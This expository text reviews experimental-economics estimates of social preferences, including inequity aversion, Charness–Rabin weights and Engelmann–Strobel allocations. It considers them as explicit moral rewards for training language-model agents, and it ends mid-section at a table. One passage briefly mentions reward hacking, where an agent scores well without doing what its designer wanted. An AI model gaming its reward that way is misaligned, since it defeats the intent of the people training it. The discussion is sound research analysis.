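# Estimated social preference models and the design of moral reward functions for language-model agents

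## Social utility functions and moral rewards

A social preference is a willingness to give something up because of what other people receive or how they behaved. Since the late 1990s, experimental economists have written formulas for such preferences, estimated their parameters from choices people make for real money, and tested rival formulas against one another. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best known formula in 1999, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels another in 2000, and Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin a third in 2002. Some AI researchers now use similar formulas to score a language model's choices during training, so that the model learns to act by a stated moral standard.

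### Five games

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of games that strangers play once, anonymously and for money. Fehr and Charness (2023) explain in their review of the field, *Social Preferences*, that these conditions are used so that players who give up money are not doing so to protect a reputation or earn a later favour.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a second player who has no say, so a self-interested dictator would keep everything. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators give something and gifts average 28.3% of the sum.

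In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split of a sum of money, and if the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers offer 40% of the sum on average, and responders reject 16% of positive offers, even though accepting would earn them more.

In the trust game, an investor can send part of an endowment to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A self-interested trustee would return nothing, and an investor who foresees this would send nothing. Yet investors sent half of their endowment on average across the 162 replications that Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected in *Trust games*. Trustees also sent money back, returning 34% of what they had available in *The determinants of trust*, a study of representative samples in six rich countries.

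In a public goods game, each member of a group divides an endowment between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally among the group, but each unit contributed returns less than one unit to its contributor. Purely self-interested players would therefore contribute nothing, but *Aging and wisdom*, a review of economic games, reports an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment across 27 studies.

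In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first mover cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees that choice before making the same decision. The second mover always earns more by defecting. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) reports results from six versions of this game, run with 136 people at Tilburg University. Second movers cooperated 31% of the time when the first mover had cooperated and 6% of the time when the first mover had defected.

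That 31% is an average over games in which the second mover had to give up very different amounts to return the first mover's cooperation. In one of the six versions, the second mover gave up 5 points by cooperating, and half of the subjects cooperated. In another, the loss was 45 points, and 15% cooperated. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) varied the payoffs across eight such games and found that few second movers matched the first mover's choice in all eight. Most changed strategy as the payoffs changed. Sorting people into cooperators and defectors therefore loses most of what matters. A useful description has to include how large a loss makes a given person stop cooperating.

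### From choices to a formula

A social utility function is a formula that scores an outcome for a person by their own payoff and the payoffs of others. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

A selfish person has w = 0, an altruist has a positive w, and a spiteful person has a negative w. No single weight explains behavior in all the games. A dictator who gives away money must value the other player's payoff positively, while a responder who gives up money to punish a stingy offer must value it negatively, and Fehr and Charness stress that the same people do both. Richer formulas handle this in various ways; Fehr and Schmidt's, for instance, lets the sign of the weight depend on whether the person is ahead of or behind the other player. One weight is still enough to show how estimation works.

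Structural estimation means finding the parameter values of a stated utility function that best account for observed choices. The researcher first commits to a formula, here the weighted sum. The formula alone predicts that a person always takes the option with the higher utility, and a single contrary choice would refute it, so the next step is to turn utilities into probabilities. The usual device is the logit rule, under which the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(u(a)/λ):

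P(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / [exp(u(a)/λ) + exp(u(b)/λ) + …]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The parameter λ is choice noise, which sets how often a person picks an option with lower estimated utility. The rule follows if a person's true utility is the formula's value plus a random term that covers everything the formula leaves out and has a particular bell-like distribution.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma run in Tilburg, the second mover gains little by defecting. After the first mover has cooperated, the second mover can cooperate, which gives both players 75 points, or defect, which gives the second mover 80 and the first mover 20. This example uses Van Leeuwen and Alger's payoffs but a simpler formula than theirs, which also allowed for risk aversion. If the second mover puts a weight of w = 0.2 on the first mover's payoff, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2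 × 75 = 75 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. With the noise parameter λ = 10, the probability of cooperating is exp(7.5) / [exp(7.5) + exp(6.8)], or about 0.67. It rises to 0.97 with λ = 2 and falls to 0.53 with λ = 50. A wholly selfish person with λ = 10 would still cooperate 38% of the time because of noise in their choices, so one act of cooperation is weak evidence of a social preference.

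The last step is to choose the parameters that make the observed choices most probable taken together. Suppose that the same person cooperates in the cheap game but defects in the expensive one, where mutual cooperation pays 45 each and defection pays 90 to the second mover and 10 to the first. The likelihood of a candidate weight is the product of the probabilities that it gives to the two observed choices. With λ held at 10:

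| Weight w | P(cooperates when it costs 5) | P(defects when cooperating costs 45) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The best-fitting weight is about 0.33, but two choices are far too few to trust that estimate. Any weight between roughly 0.08 and 0.56 ranks both observed choices highest, and once λ is also free to shrink, every weight in that range fits perfectly. This is why Fehr and Charness insist on many decisions at many different prices. Van Leeuwen and Alger had each subject make every decision in 18 games and estimated three preference weights and λ for each person. Even so, 27 of the 136 subjects had at least one estimate so extreme that the two economists suspected these subjects either followed a decision rule the formula doesn't cover or chose too noisily for any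 formula to fit.

Researchers can also pool everyone's choices and fit one set of parameters to them, as if a single decision-maker, whom economists call the representative agent, had made them all. Pooling solves the shortage of data but hides the differences between people.

*Theory as data compression* (2026) compared strict versions of several social preference models with versions that allow for error, and found that adding a noise term improved fit enough to justify the modest extra complexity. But the noise term also makes the models harder to interpret. Whatever the formula misses about a person, whether a norm, a misreading of the instructions or a different idea of fairness, is absorbed into λ and looks like carelessness.

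### What it means to predict well

A good fit to the choices used to estimate a model is weak evidence that the model is right, because a flexible formula can fit almost any data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of flexibility that generates random patterns of behaviour and measures how well the model can fit them. A score of 0 means that the model can match any pattern, and 1 means that it does no better than a crude baseline. A popular version of prospect theory, the leading model of choice under risk, scores 0.28 on simple two-outcome lotteries, so its excellent fit to real data on those lotteries may be due more to its flexibility than to its being correct.

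Out-of-sample prediction is a stricter test. The researcher hides some of the choices, estimates the parameters on the rest and then predicts the hidden ones. A common variant splits the data into, say, ten parts and hides each part in turn. Liang also describes a measure called completeness, which is the model's improvement over a naive guess as a share of the improvement that the best possible prediction would achieve. Researchers often use a flexible machine-learning algorithm to approximate that best prediction. All of this testing is still within one task, however, with hidden choices of the same kind as the visible ones.

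A model that predicts held-out choices well may still predict behaviour poorly in a new task. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated two economic models and two machine-learning algorithms on the prices that one group of subjects put on lotteries, then used them to predict another group's prices. The algorithms predicted better within a group, but the economic models were more reliable across groups. When both groups had priced the same lotteries, the two approaches performed almost equally well, and the economic models did better only when the lotteries were new. Their few meaningful parameters can let them extrapolate to lotteries outside the data used to estimate them.

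That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a laboratory utility function elsewhere, but it concerns lotteries, and weights on other people's payoffs may not transfer as well as attitudes to risk. Liang also describes work with Drew Fudenberg on a simple model of strategic play, in which people choose the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. The model predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to look for games in which it would fail and paid people to play them, and it did fail. The games that experimenters had happened to pick had made the model look better than it was. Reward functions can have the same problem, because a training process that searches for high scores can also reach situations that the formula's designer never tried.

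### Rewards for language models

A language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that its internal weights determine. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that someone has to write. The trainer pairs each answer with a prompt and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable.

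Reinforcement learning can train a language model without example answers. The model generates a response, a reward function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because optimizing for reward alone can leave the model unable to write coherent text.

An agent's reward can be learned from human judgments or specified directly by a designer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) describe in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* as the prevailing practice, people rank pairs or sets of responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Any moral standard the raters applied remains implicit in the second model's parameters. An explicit moral reward is a formula,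 written by the designer, that scores the agent's actions or their outcomes by a moral standard. In a two-player game, the formula can be as short as the sum of both players' points, which is one of the rewards Tennant and colleagues tried.

Proponents argue that a formula is transparent, since anyone can read it, dispute it and change a term. Human ratings are expensive, and according to *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a formula saves money because the scoring runs automatically. Tennant and colleagues add that human raters are often unrepresentative of the people whose values the model should reflect. In an earlier survey, *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) also argue that a reward that directly encodes the intended value leaves less room for reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what the designer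 wanted.

The *Roadmap* lists the drawbacks of written rewards as simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt to users with different moral views, and it proposes combining written rewards with learned ones. Tennant and colleagues concede that the designer must specify a reward for each environment, whereas human raters can judge text about anything. A reward built on total payoff also requires the agent, or whoever trains it, to know what the other party received. This is trivial in a matrix game but may be the hardest part of the problem in a contract negotiation.

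The claim to transparency also needs qualifying, because readers can inspect the formula but not the behaviour a model learns from it. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a learning agent may fail to acquire the values its designer intended. They also leave open which values to encode, treating them as an interchangeable part for the user to supply. If the formula has weights, the user must choose numbers for them, and twenty-five years of estimated social utility functions look like an obvious source.

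A utility function estimated on people should predict what they do, including their mistakes and grudges, whereas a reward function should lead an optimiser to behaviour that somebody would want. When a trainer maximises a reward r minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is a model that chooses action a with probability proportional to p(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where p(a) is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. This is nearly the logit rule, but economists estimate λ from how erratically people behave, while the trainer picks β. A small β pushes the agent towards choosing the highest-scoring action every time.

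In the cheap prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has the higher utility whenever w exceeds 0.083. For a person with λ = 10, the model predicts cooperation 48% of the time at w = 0.07 and 52% at w = 0.10, a difference that would take thousands of observed choices to establish. An agent trained hard to maximize the same utility function would never cooperate at 0.07 and always cooperate at 0.10, so an error in w that barely changes predictions about people can reverse the agent's behavior.

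It is also unclear whether a designer should use the parameter values that best fit human behavior. In the ultimatum game, responders who reject low offers leave both players with nothing, and a formula that predicts these rejections needs a term that makes rejecting worth more than accepting. In a reward function, the same term would reward an agent for making someone else worse off. A designer could copy, alter or drop the term, and the choice depends partly on how accurately the estimated formulas describe people's behavior.

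## Inequity aversion: the Fehr–Schmidt model and two decades of estimates

Responders in ultimatum games turn down real money rather than accept a small share. Put several responders in competition for the same offer, though, and most of them will take next to nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, argued that one formula could explain both results if some people dislike unequal outcomes and others care only about money. For two players, the formula is

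Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the person's own payoff and xⱼ is the other player's. The person loses α units of utility (the envy weight) for each unit they are behind, and β (the guilt weight) for each unit they are ahead. Someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 values a 60–40 split in their own favor at 60 − 0.25 × 20 = 55, and the reverse split at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. The model is the weighted sum from the previous section, except that the weight on the other player's payoff changes sign, from β when the person is ahead to −α when they are behind.

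Fehr and Schmidt restricted the weights to α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. Requiring β to be at least zero excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist but argued that they hardly affect the outcomes of the games in question. Keeping β below 1 excludes anyone who would throw away a dollar to shrink their own lead. The condition α ≥ β means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, as it did in an earlier study that asked people to rank pairs of payoffs. The weight on envy, α, has no upper limit. A person with α = 4 would give up a dollar to cost a richer opponent $1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt thought bargaining experiments showed that some people are that envious.

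The formula also treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defended this assumption for the laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns roles at random. They said that outside the laboratory, whom people compare themselves with and what they count as fair are empirical questions.

With n players, each person compares themselves with every other player in turn, and the formula averages the gaps:

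Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other n − 1 players. Inequality between two of them matters only through the gap between each one's payoff and that of the player making the comparison.

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000) proposed a close alternative to the Fehr–Schmidt model, called ERC for equity, reciprocity and competition. In their model, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. Utility rises with that share up to an equal share, 1/n, and falls beyond it. Fehr and Charness point out that a person in this model does not care how the rest of the money is divided among the others.

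The two models therefore make different predictions about some three-person choices. Suppose one person receives 5 either way and chooses whether the other two receive 5 each or 10 and 0. The chooser's share is a third in both cases, so the ERC model predicts indifference. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the unequal option lowers the chooser's utility by 2.5α + 2.5β, because the chooser is 5 behind one person and 5 ahead of the other. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the chooser would give up to 1.25 of their own payoff to keep the other two equal. An ERC chooser would pay nothing, since paying would lower both their payoff and their share.

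### Two thresholds

In an ultimatum game over a pie of size 1, rejecting leaves no money and no inequality, so its utility is zero. If the responder accepts a share s below one half, the proposer gets 1 − s, the gap is 1 − 2s, and utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 accepts offers of 20% or more, and one with α = 0.75 requires at least 30%. This threshold rises with α but stays below 50%. Responders always accept half or more because, when β is below 1, their guilt about getting the larger share is always smaller than the payoff they would lose by rejecting.

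A dictator who gives away a share s of up to one half has utility 1 − s − β(1 − 2s). Each extra unit given costs the dictator one unit of money and narrows the gap by two, so giving raises utility only when β exceeds 0.5. The dictator keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and gives exactly half if β is above 0.5, because giving more than half would leave the dictator with less than the recipient. At exactly 0.5, every gift from nothing to half is equally good. No value of β therefore makes a gift of, say, 28% the single best choice.

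Proposers in the ultimatum game make the same calculation but must also consider the risk of rejection. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half out of guilt. A proposer with a lower β offers only enough to be accepted, so a generous offer may come from a selfish proposer who expects an envious responder.

Competition makes the splits much more unequal. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to have a single responder accept their offer. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically the whole pie. A losing proposer ends up behind the responder anyway, and can earn a little money and get ahead of the other losers by bidding slightly more. Fehr and Schmidt proved that this incentive drives the winning offer up to the entire pie for any combination of α and β. In a second experiment, one proposer faced competing responders, and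 by the fifth round 71% of the responders were willing to accept zero. The model has several possible equilibria in this case, but a single responder with no envy rules out all those with a positive offer. The other responders cannot prevent the inequality by refusing, so they might as well accept.

Selfish-looking behavior in a market is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a person gives to inequality. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on the Fehr–Schmidt formula should bid much like a selfish agent when it competes against other bidders.

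### Choosing the first weights

To compare the model with data, Fehr and Schmidt had to choose weights for a population. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) lists Fehr and Schmidt's values. The last column follows from the two thresholds.

| Weight | Value | Share of people | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0 | 30% | Accepts any offer |
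| | 0.5 | 30% | Accepts 25% or more |
| | 1 | 30% | Accepts 33% or more |
| | 4 | 10% | Accepts 44% or more |
| Guilt (β) | 0 | 30% | Keeps everything as dictator |
| | 0.25 | 30% | Keeps everything as dictator |
| | 0.6 | 40% | Gives half as dictator |

These parameter values predict ultimatum offers fairly well. A selfish proposer who knows the distribution does best by offering a third of the pie. Nine in ten responders accept that, so the proposer expects to keep 60% of the pie on average, compared with 56% from a safe offer of 44%, which every responder accepts. A proposer with β = 0.25 narrowly prefers the safe offer, and one with β = 0.6 offers half. The average predicted offer is 43%, close to the 40% that people actually offer. However, the model predicts far too few rejections. Only selfish proposers risk rejection, so responders should reject about 3% of offers, compared with 16%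 in the experiments that Cochard and Flage cite.

Fehr and Schmidt's choice of numbers led to an unusually bitter dispute. Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, attacked their work in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), which he called a pamphlet and emailed to more than 300 game theorists. Ten friends had helped him moderate its "excessively outraged tone". Binmore and Shaked (2010), published in *Experimental Economics*, dropped two of the three original charges, which were that the reasoning about public goods games contained an error and that the market games did not show what Fehr and Schmidt took them to show. It kept the charge that Fehr and Schmidt had not really derived their distribution from ultimatum data and had not shown that it explained behavior in four other games. It also objected that three later papers on contracts used a different distribution.

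Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had picked a distribution of weights consistent with the ultimatum evidence, and had never claimed to have estimated the weights or to have found the only distribution that fits. In 1999 they had already called their test of it "rather crude". They thought much of the dispute was about the word "calibration".

This is a reasonable defense against the charge of overclaiming, but it is also an admission that the 1999 weights were not measurements. Ultimatum data could hardly have identified them precisely. Raising α from 4 to 10 moves the lowest acceptable offer only from 44% to 48%. Proposers with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 would both offer a third to the population in the table, and every proposer with β above 0.5 would offer half.

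Both sides were partly right about the four other games. Binmore and Shaked accepted that the model did no worse than pure self-interest in the two market games and in public goods games without punishment. But it also did little better, because the two theories make nearly the same predictions there. The model adds an explanation of how people who care about fairness come to behave selfishly.

The fourth game was a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Binmore and Shaked criticized Fehr and Schmidt for using results from groups that stayed together, which cooperate more than groups the experimenter reshuffles. Fehr and Schmidt answered that this made no difference to the theory. With enough people willing to punish, the model allows any level of contribution from zero to the full endowment. In the same reply, they dismissed Binmore and Shaked's explanation,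 that a game's framing triggers one social norm or another, because "a theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing". The same objection applies to their own model in the punishment game.

Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model by citing many experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. In a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. Evidence that people dislike inequality does not show that 30% of them have an envy weight of 0.5, as the 1999 distribution assumes. Theorists went on to use that distribution as a benchmark for policy recommendations, though better numbers had to come from structural estimation.

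### 289 estimates

Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi searched 1,916 articles for estimates of the two weights. They found 40 articles with 289 estimates, 145 of α and 144 of β, from studies in 11 countries. Most subjects were students. Most estimates describe a group. About a quarter come from fitting a representative agent, and more than half are means or medians of weights estimated person by person.

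Nunnari and Pozzi averaged the estimates with a statistical model that gives more weight to precise ones, allows the true value to vary from study to study, and takes account of studies that contribute many estimates. Their figures for the two weights are:

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.266 to 0.396 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.33 | 0.25 |
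| Median | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Estimates at or below zero | 57 of 145 | 21 of 144 |

The average group is inequity averse. Its guilt weight is close to the 1999 average of 0.315, but its envy weight, α, is only a little over half the 1999 average of 0.85. The median α is much lower than the mean because a few very large estimates, including one of 4.5, pull the mean up. Almost 40% of the α estimates are zero or negative. People with a negative α would pay to raise someone else's payoff even when that person is already ahead.

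The intervals describe uncertainty about the average, so they are a poor guide to what the next study will find. Sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variation among the estimates of either weight. The rest reflects real differences between and within studies, in subjects, tasks or methods of estimation.

Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt holds for the weighted means, though the difference is not statistically significant. The envy weight α exceeded the guilt weight β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates. The correlation between the two weights was 0.04, and Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that envy and guilt are separate traits. Most of their data points describe groups, so the correlation is weak evidence about individuals, but they cite several experiments that support the same conclusion.

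The estimates depend heavily on the kind of task. In Nunnari and Pozzi's regressions, α is about 0.24 in individual decisions, such as dictator games, and 0.83 in strategic ones, such as ultimatum games. The guilt weight is lower in strategic decisions, at about 0.23 compared with 0.37 in individual ones.

A likely reason is that a responder who rejects a low offer may be angry at the proposer as well as unhappy about being behind. The formula has no term for retaliation, so the estimate of α includes any such anger. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the gap the same way. They suggest that guilt is stronger in individual decisions because the person deciding is solely responsible for the result. A designer who took α from ultimatum games would therefore include a desire for revenge in a term meant to represent dislike of inequality.

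The meta-analysis also uses the weights to calculate how much people would pay to change another's earnings, and one of its two figures is wrong. Nunnari and Pozzi correctly use β/(1 − β) to find that the average person would pay $0.49 to raise another's earnings by a dollar when ahead. They use α/(1 − α) to find that the same person would pay $0.87 to lower another's earnings by a dollar when behind. But each dollar spent also puts the person a dollar further behind, so the correct formula is α/(1 + α), which gives about $0.32. Using the published figure to set an agent's willingness to punish would make it nearly three times too high.

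Selective publication could have distorted the averages as well. Nunnari and Pozzi found suspiciously few imprecise estimates of strongly negative α or large positive β. They also found a jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold of statistical significance. A standard correction lowers α from 0.47 to 0.34 and raises β from 0.33 to 0.40.

Nunnari and Pozzi nonetheless see no compelling evidence of bias. Some common tasks cannot produce a negative estimate, which would create the same gaps. The reported p-values also cluster well below the significance threshold, as expected when an effect is real. The p-values are good evidence that the average weights are not zero, but weaker evidence that their estimated sizes are right. The correction reverses the order of the two weights, and α fell to 0.19 when Nunnari and Pozzi applied it only to estimates with reported standard errors.

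The averages have also changed as the collection has grown. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), an earlier version with 85 estimates from 26 articles, reported means of 0.426 for α (envy) and 0.290 for β (guilt). Fehr and Charness cite a later count of 297 estimates from 41 articles. One draft of their review gives the means as 0.434 and 0.337, and a later draft gives them as 0.533 and 0.326. The mean guilt weight has stayed near 0.3, while the mean envy weight has varied more.

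### A dictator with average weights

A responder with the mean envy weight of 0.467 accepts any offer of at least 24% of the pie, which is believable for one person. But a dictator with the mean guilt weight of 0.331 who maximizes the formula exactly gives nothing, because the weight is below 0.5. Real dictators give 28% on average, and 64% of them give something. The top of the interval, the figure for individual decisions and the bias-corrected mean are also below 0.5, so they lead to the same wrong prediction.

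Much of the gap comes from averaging people before predicting what they do. The 1999 population has a mean β of 0.315, slightly lower than the meta-analytic mean, yet 40% of its members have β = 0.6 and give half the pie, so the average gift is 20%. Fehr and Charness put typical dictator giving at about 20%, so the 1999 population may predict giving better than a comparison with the 28% figure suggests. It still has too few givers, 40% instead of 64%, and none of them gives less than half.

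Choice noise can produce such gifts. Suppose a dictator with the mean weights divides 100 points, can give in steps of 10, and chooses by the logit rule with noise level λ. With λ = 10, the average gift is 16 points and the dictator gives nothing 33% of the time, close to the 36% of real dictators who give nothing. With λ = 30, the average gift rises to 27 points, which is about the size of real gifts, but the dictator gives nothing only 19% of the time and gives away more than half 12% of the time. No single value of λ matches both the average gift and the share of people who give nothing. At λ = 30, even a completely selfish dictator would give 22 points by mistake, so most of the apparent generosity would come from noise rather than guilt.

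The remaining possibility is that guilt is nonlinear in the gap. Fehr and Schmidt made it proportional for simplicity, and they acknowledged that some dictators seem to behave otherwise. Suppose instead that guilt grows with the square of the gap, so that small gaps hurt very little and large ones hurt a lot. With a pie of 1 and guilt of b × (1 − 2s)², the best gift is s = ½ − 1/(8b) as long as b is above 0.25. Setting b = 0.576 gives a gift of 28%. The ERC model can also produce intermediate gifts because it does not require utility to be linear in the share.

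Curvature of this kind has less support in the estimates. Nunnari and Pozzi report that Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest added squared gaps to the formula in 2008 and found that disutility from inequality rose almost linearly on one side of equality and at a decreasing rate on the other. For a dictator to give an amount between nothing and an equal split, it would have to rise at an increasing rate. Differences between people, with some noise, therefore seem to explain average giving better, even if some individuals do have curved preferences.

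If a designer puts the two mean weights into a moral reward and trains an agent to maximize it, the agent's behavior will reflect none of this variety. In the dictator game, it would learn to keep everything, although most of the people whose choices produced the estimates would probably have given something. To make the agent give 28%, the designer would have to change the model's functional form.

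## Total payoff, the worst-off and the price of giving: allocation experiments

A person who gives money away may dislike being ahead, want to raise the total payoff, or want to help whoever has least. Most of the games described so far cannot separate these motives. For example, a second mover who returns cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma raises both the total and the lowest payoff, and also removes the gap between the players' payoffs.

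Rejections in the ultimatum game are just as ambiguous, because they may come from anger as well as envy. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, pointed out that the responder can hurt the proposer only by rejecting, which also closes the gap between their payoffs, so a rejection doesn't show whether the responder cares about the gap at all. They designed games that separate the motives and wrote a formula that contains the rival theories as special cases.

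### Weights for being ahead, being behind and being wronged

The formula is a weighted sum in which the weight on the other player depends on the situation:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff, where w = ρr + σs + θq

Here r is 1 when the person is ahead, s is 1 when the person is behind, and each is otherwise 0. The term q is nonzero only when the other player has misbehaved by acting selfishly at the expense of social welfare. The person weights the other player's payoff by ρ (rho) when ahead and σ (sigma) when behind, and θ (theta) shifts that weight after misbehavior.

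With θ set aside, this is the two-player Fehr–Schmidt formula in different notation. Rearranging the terms gives:

- Ahead: (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other's = own − ρ × (own − other's)
- Behind: (1 − σ) × own + σ × other's = own + σ × (other's − own)

Therefore β = ρ and α = −σ. An inequity-averse person has a positive ρ and a negative σ. In what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, both ρ and σ are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ, so the envy weight α is negative.

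In Barcelona and Berkeley, 467 participants made 1,697 decisions in 29 games. Seven of the games were two-person dictator games with two options. The other player makes no move in these games, so the chooser has nothing to be angry or grateful about. The table compares the choices in these seven games with the predictions of the 1999 Fehr–Schmidt distribution of weights. In each pair, the first number is the other player's payoff and the second is the chooser's. Two sessions played the game in the second row.

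| Options | Predicted to take the second | Took the second |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | At most 30% | 69% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 0% | 49% |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | 70% | 0% |
| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | 0% | 33% |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | 70% | 73% |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | 40% | 22% |

The predictions in the last two rows, for people who are ahead, are tolerable, but the others are badly wrong. Half of the choosers gave up 25 units to put someone else 375 ahead of them. Nobody gave up 200 units to destroy a richer person's 800, although the model predicts that everyone with an envy weight above one third would.

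That zero is some evidence, but not proof, that anger rather than envy drives ultimatum rejections. Even when the first player had passed up an equal split to force the same choice, only 6 of 58 people chose (0, 0), far fewer than usually reject such offers. Something in the design seems to have discouraged any destruction of payoffs.

Choosers showed anger more clearly by refusing to help. After the first player had passed up an even split of 550 each, the share of choosers who gave up 25 to create (750, 375) fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Choosers did not reward generosity. When the first player had taken a risk to help them, 38% or 39% made the sacrifice.

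Charness and Rabin then used the logit rule to fit a representative agent to all 903 choices made by second players. The last column shows the log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | ρ | σ | θ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | −593.4 |
| One weight throughout | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0 | −574.5 |
| Weight only when ahead | 0.422 | 0 | 0 | −527.9 |
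| Separate weights | 0.423 | −0.014 | 0 | −527.7 |
| Separate weights and misbehavior | 0.424 | 0.023 | −0.111 | −523.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from allowing for people's concern for those who have less than they do. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, the guilt weight β is 0.42, fairly close to the average of 0.331 that Nunnari and Pozzi found across studies. The envy weight α is practically zero, well below their average of 0.467.

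Anyone copying Charness and Rabin's formula should check the sign of q. Their text sets q to −1 after misbehavior, which would turn the θ estimate of −0.111 into extra goodwill. They interpret the estimate as a loss of goodwill, which requires q = 1. The weight on a misbehaving player who is ahead then falls from 0.023 to −0.088, so anger produces a small envy weight.

The estimates also fit the headline of the paper less well than one might expect. For groups of any size, Charness and Rabin propose that a person maximizes

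(1 − g) × own payoff + g × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

where g is the weight on the social good (they write λ, which here stands for choice noise) and δ (delta) divides it between the worst-off person and the total. With two players, the algebra gives σ/ρ = 1 − δ. The full model's estimates therefore put δ at about 0.95, which leaves almost nothing for the total. Charness and Rabin say themselves that neither social-welfare preferences nor inequity aversion fits significantly better than a model of pure charity toward the poorer player.

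Pooling all the choosers into one estimate probably hides some of the concern for the total. Sacrificing 25 to create (750, 375) requires a σ above 0.067, and half of the choosers did it. If the other half had a σ around zero or below, a single σ for everyone would come out near zero and describe neither group. The estimate also depends on which games are included, as Charness and Rabin warn. A set of games with more opportunities to punish would have pushed σ down.

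Their three-person games test more directly whether people care about the total payoff. In two of them, the chooser's own payoff was fixed and unknown, so the choice affected only how much two other people received. In the first, 54% chose (750, 375) over (400, 400). In the second, only 18% chose (1200, 0) over (400, 400), although its total was larger still. Many participants accepted a lower minimum payoff for a larger total, but most would not leave someone with nothing.

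A third game tested Ockenfels and Bolton's ERC model, which assumes that people care only about their own payoff and their share of the total. The chooser could take 575 while the others also got 575 each, or 600 while the others got 900 and 300. The chooser's share was a third either way, so ERC predicts that the chooser will take the 600. But 54% gave up 25 for the equal division. This is evidence against ERC, but it doesn't distinguish between the Fehr–Schmidt formula and a concern for the lowest payoff, since both can explain that choice.

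### Dividing money among three people

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, studied that dispute in experiments with 586 economics and business students in Berlin. In the main treatments, each student chose once among three ways of dividing money among three people, before learning which of the three they would be. Only the choice of the student who drew the decider's role counted.

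Two treatments, with 30 students each, together separate the motives of equality, total payoff and the lowest payoff, although in no single treatment does each motive favor a different option. In the "rich" game the decider has the most money, and in the "poor" game the least. Payoffs are in Deutsche Marks.

| | Rich: A | Rich: B | Rich: C | Poor: A | Poor: B | Poor: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
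| Person 1 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Decider | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 23 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| Lowest payoff | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
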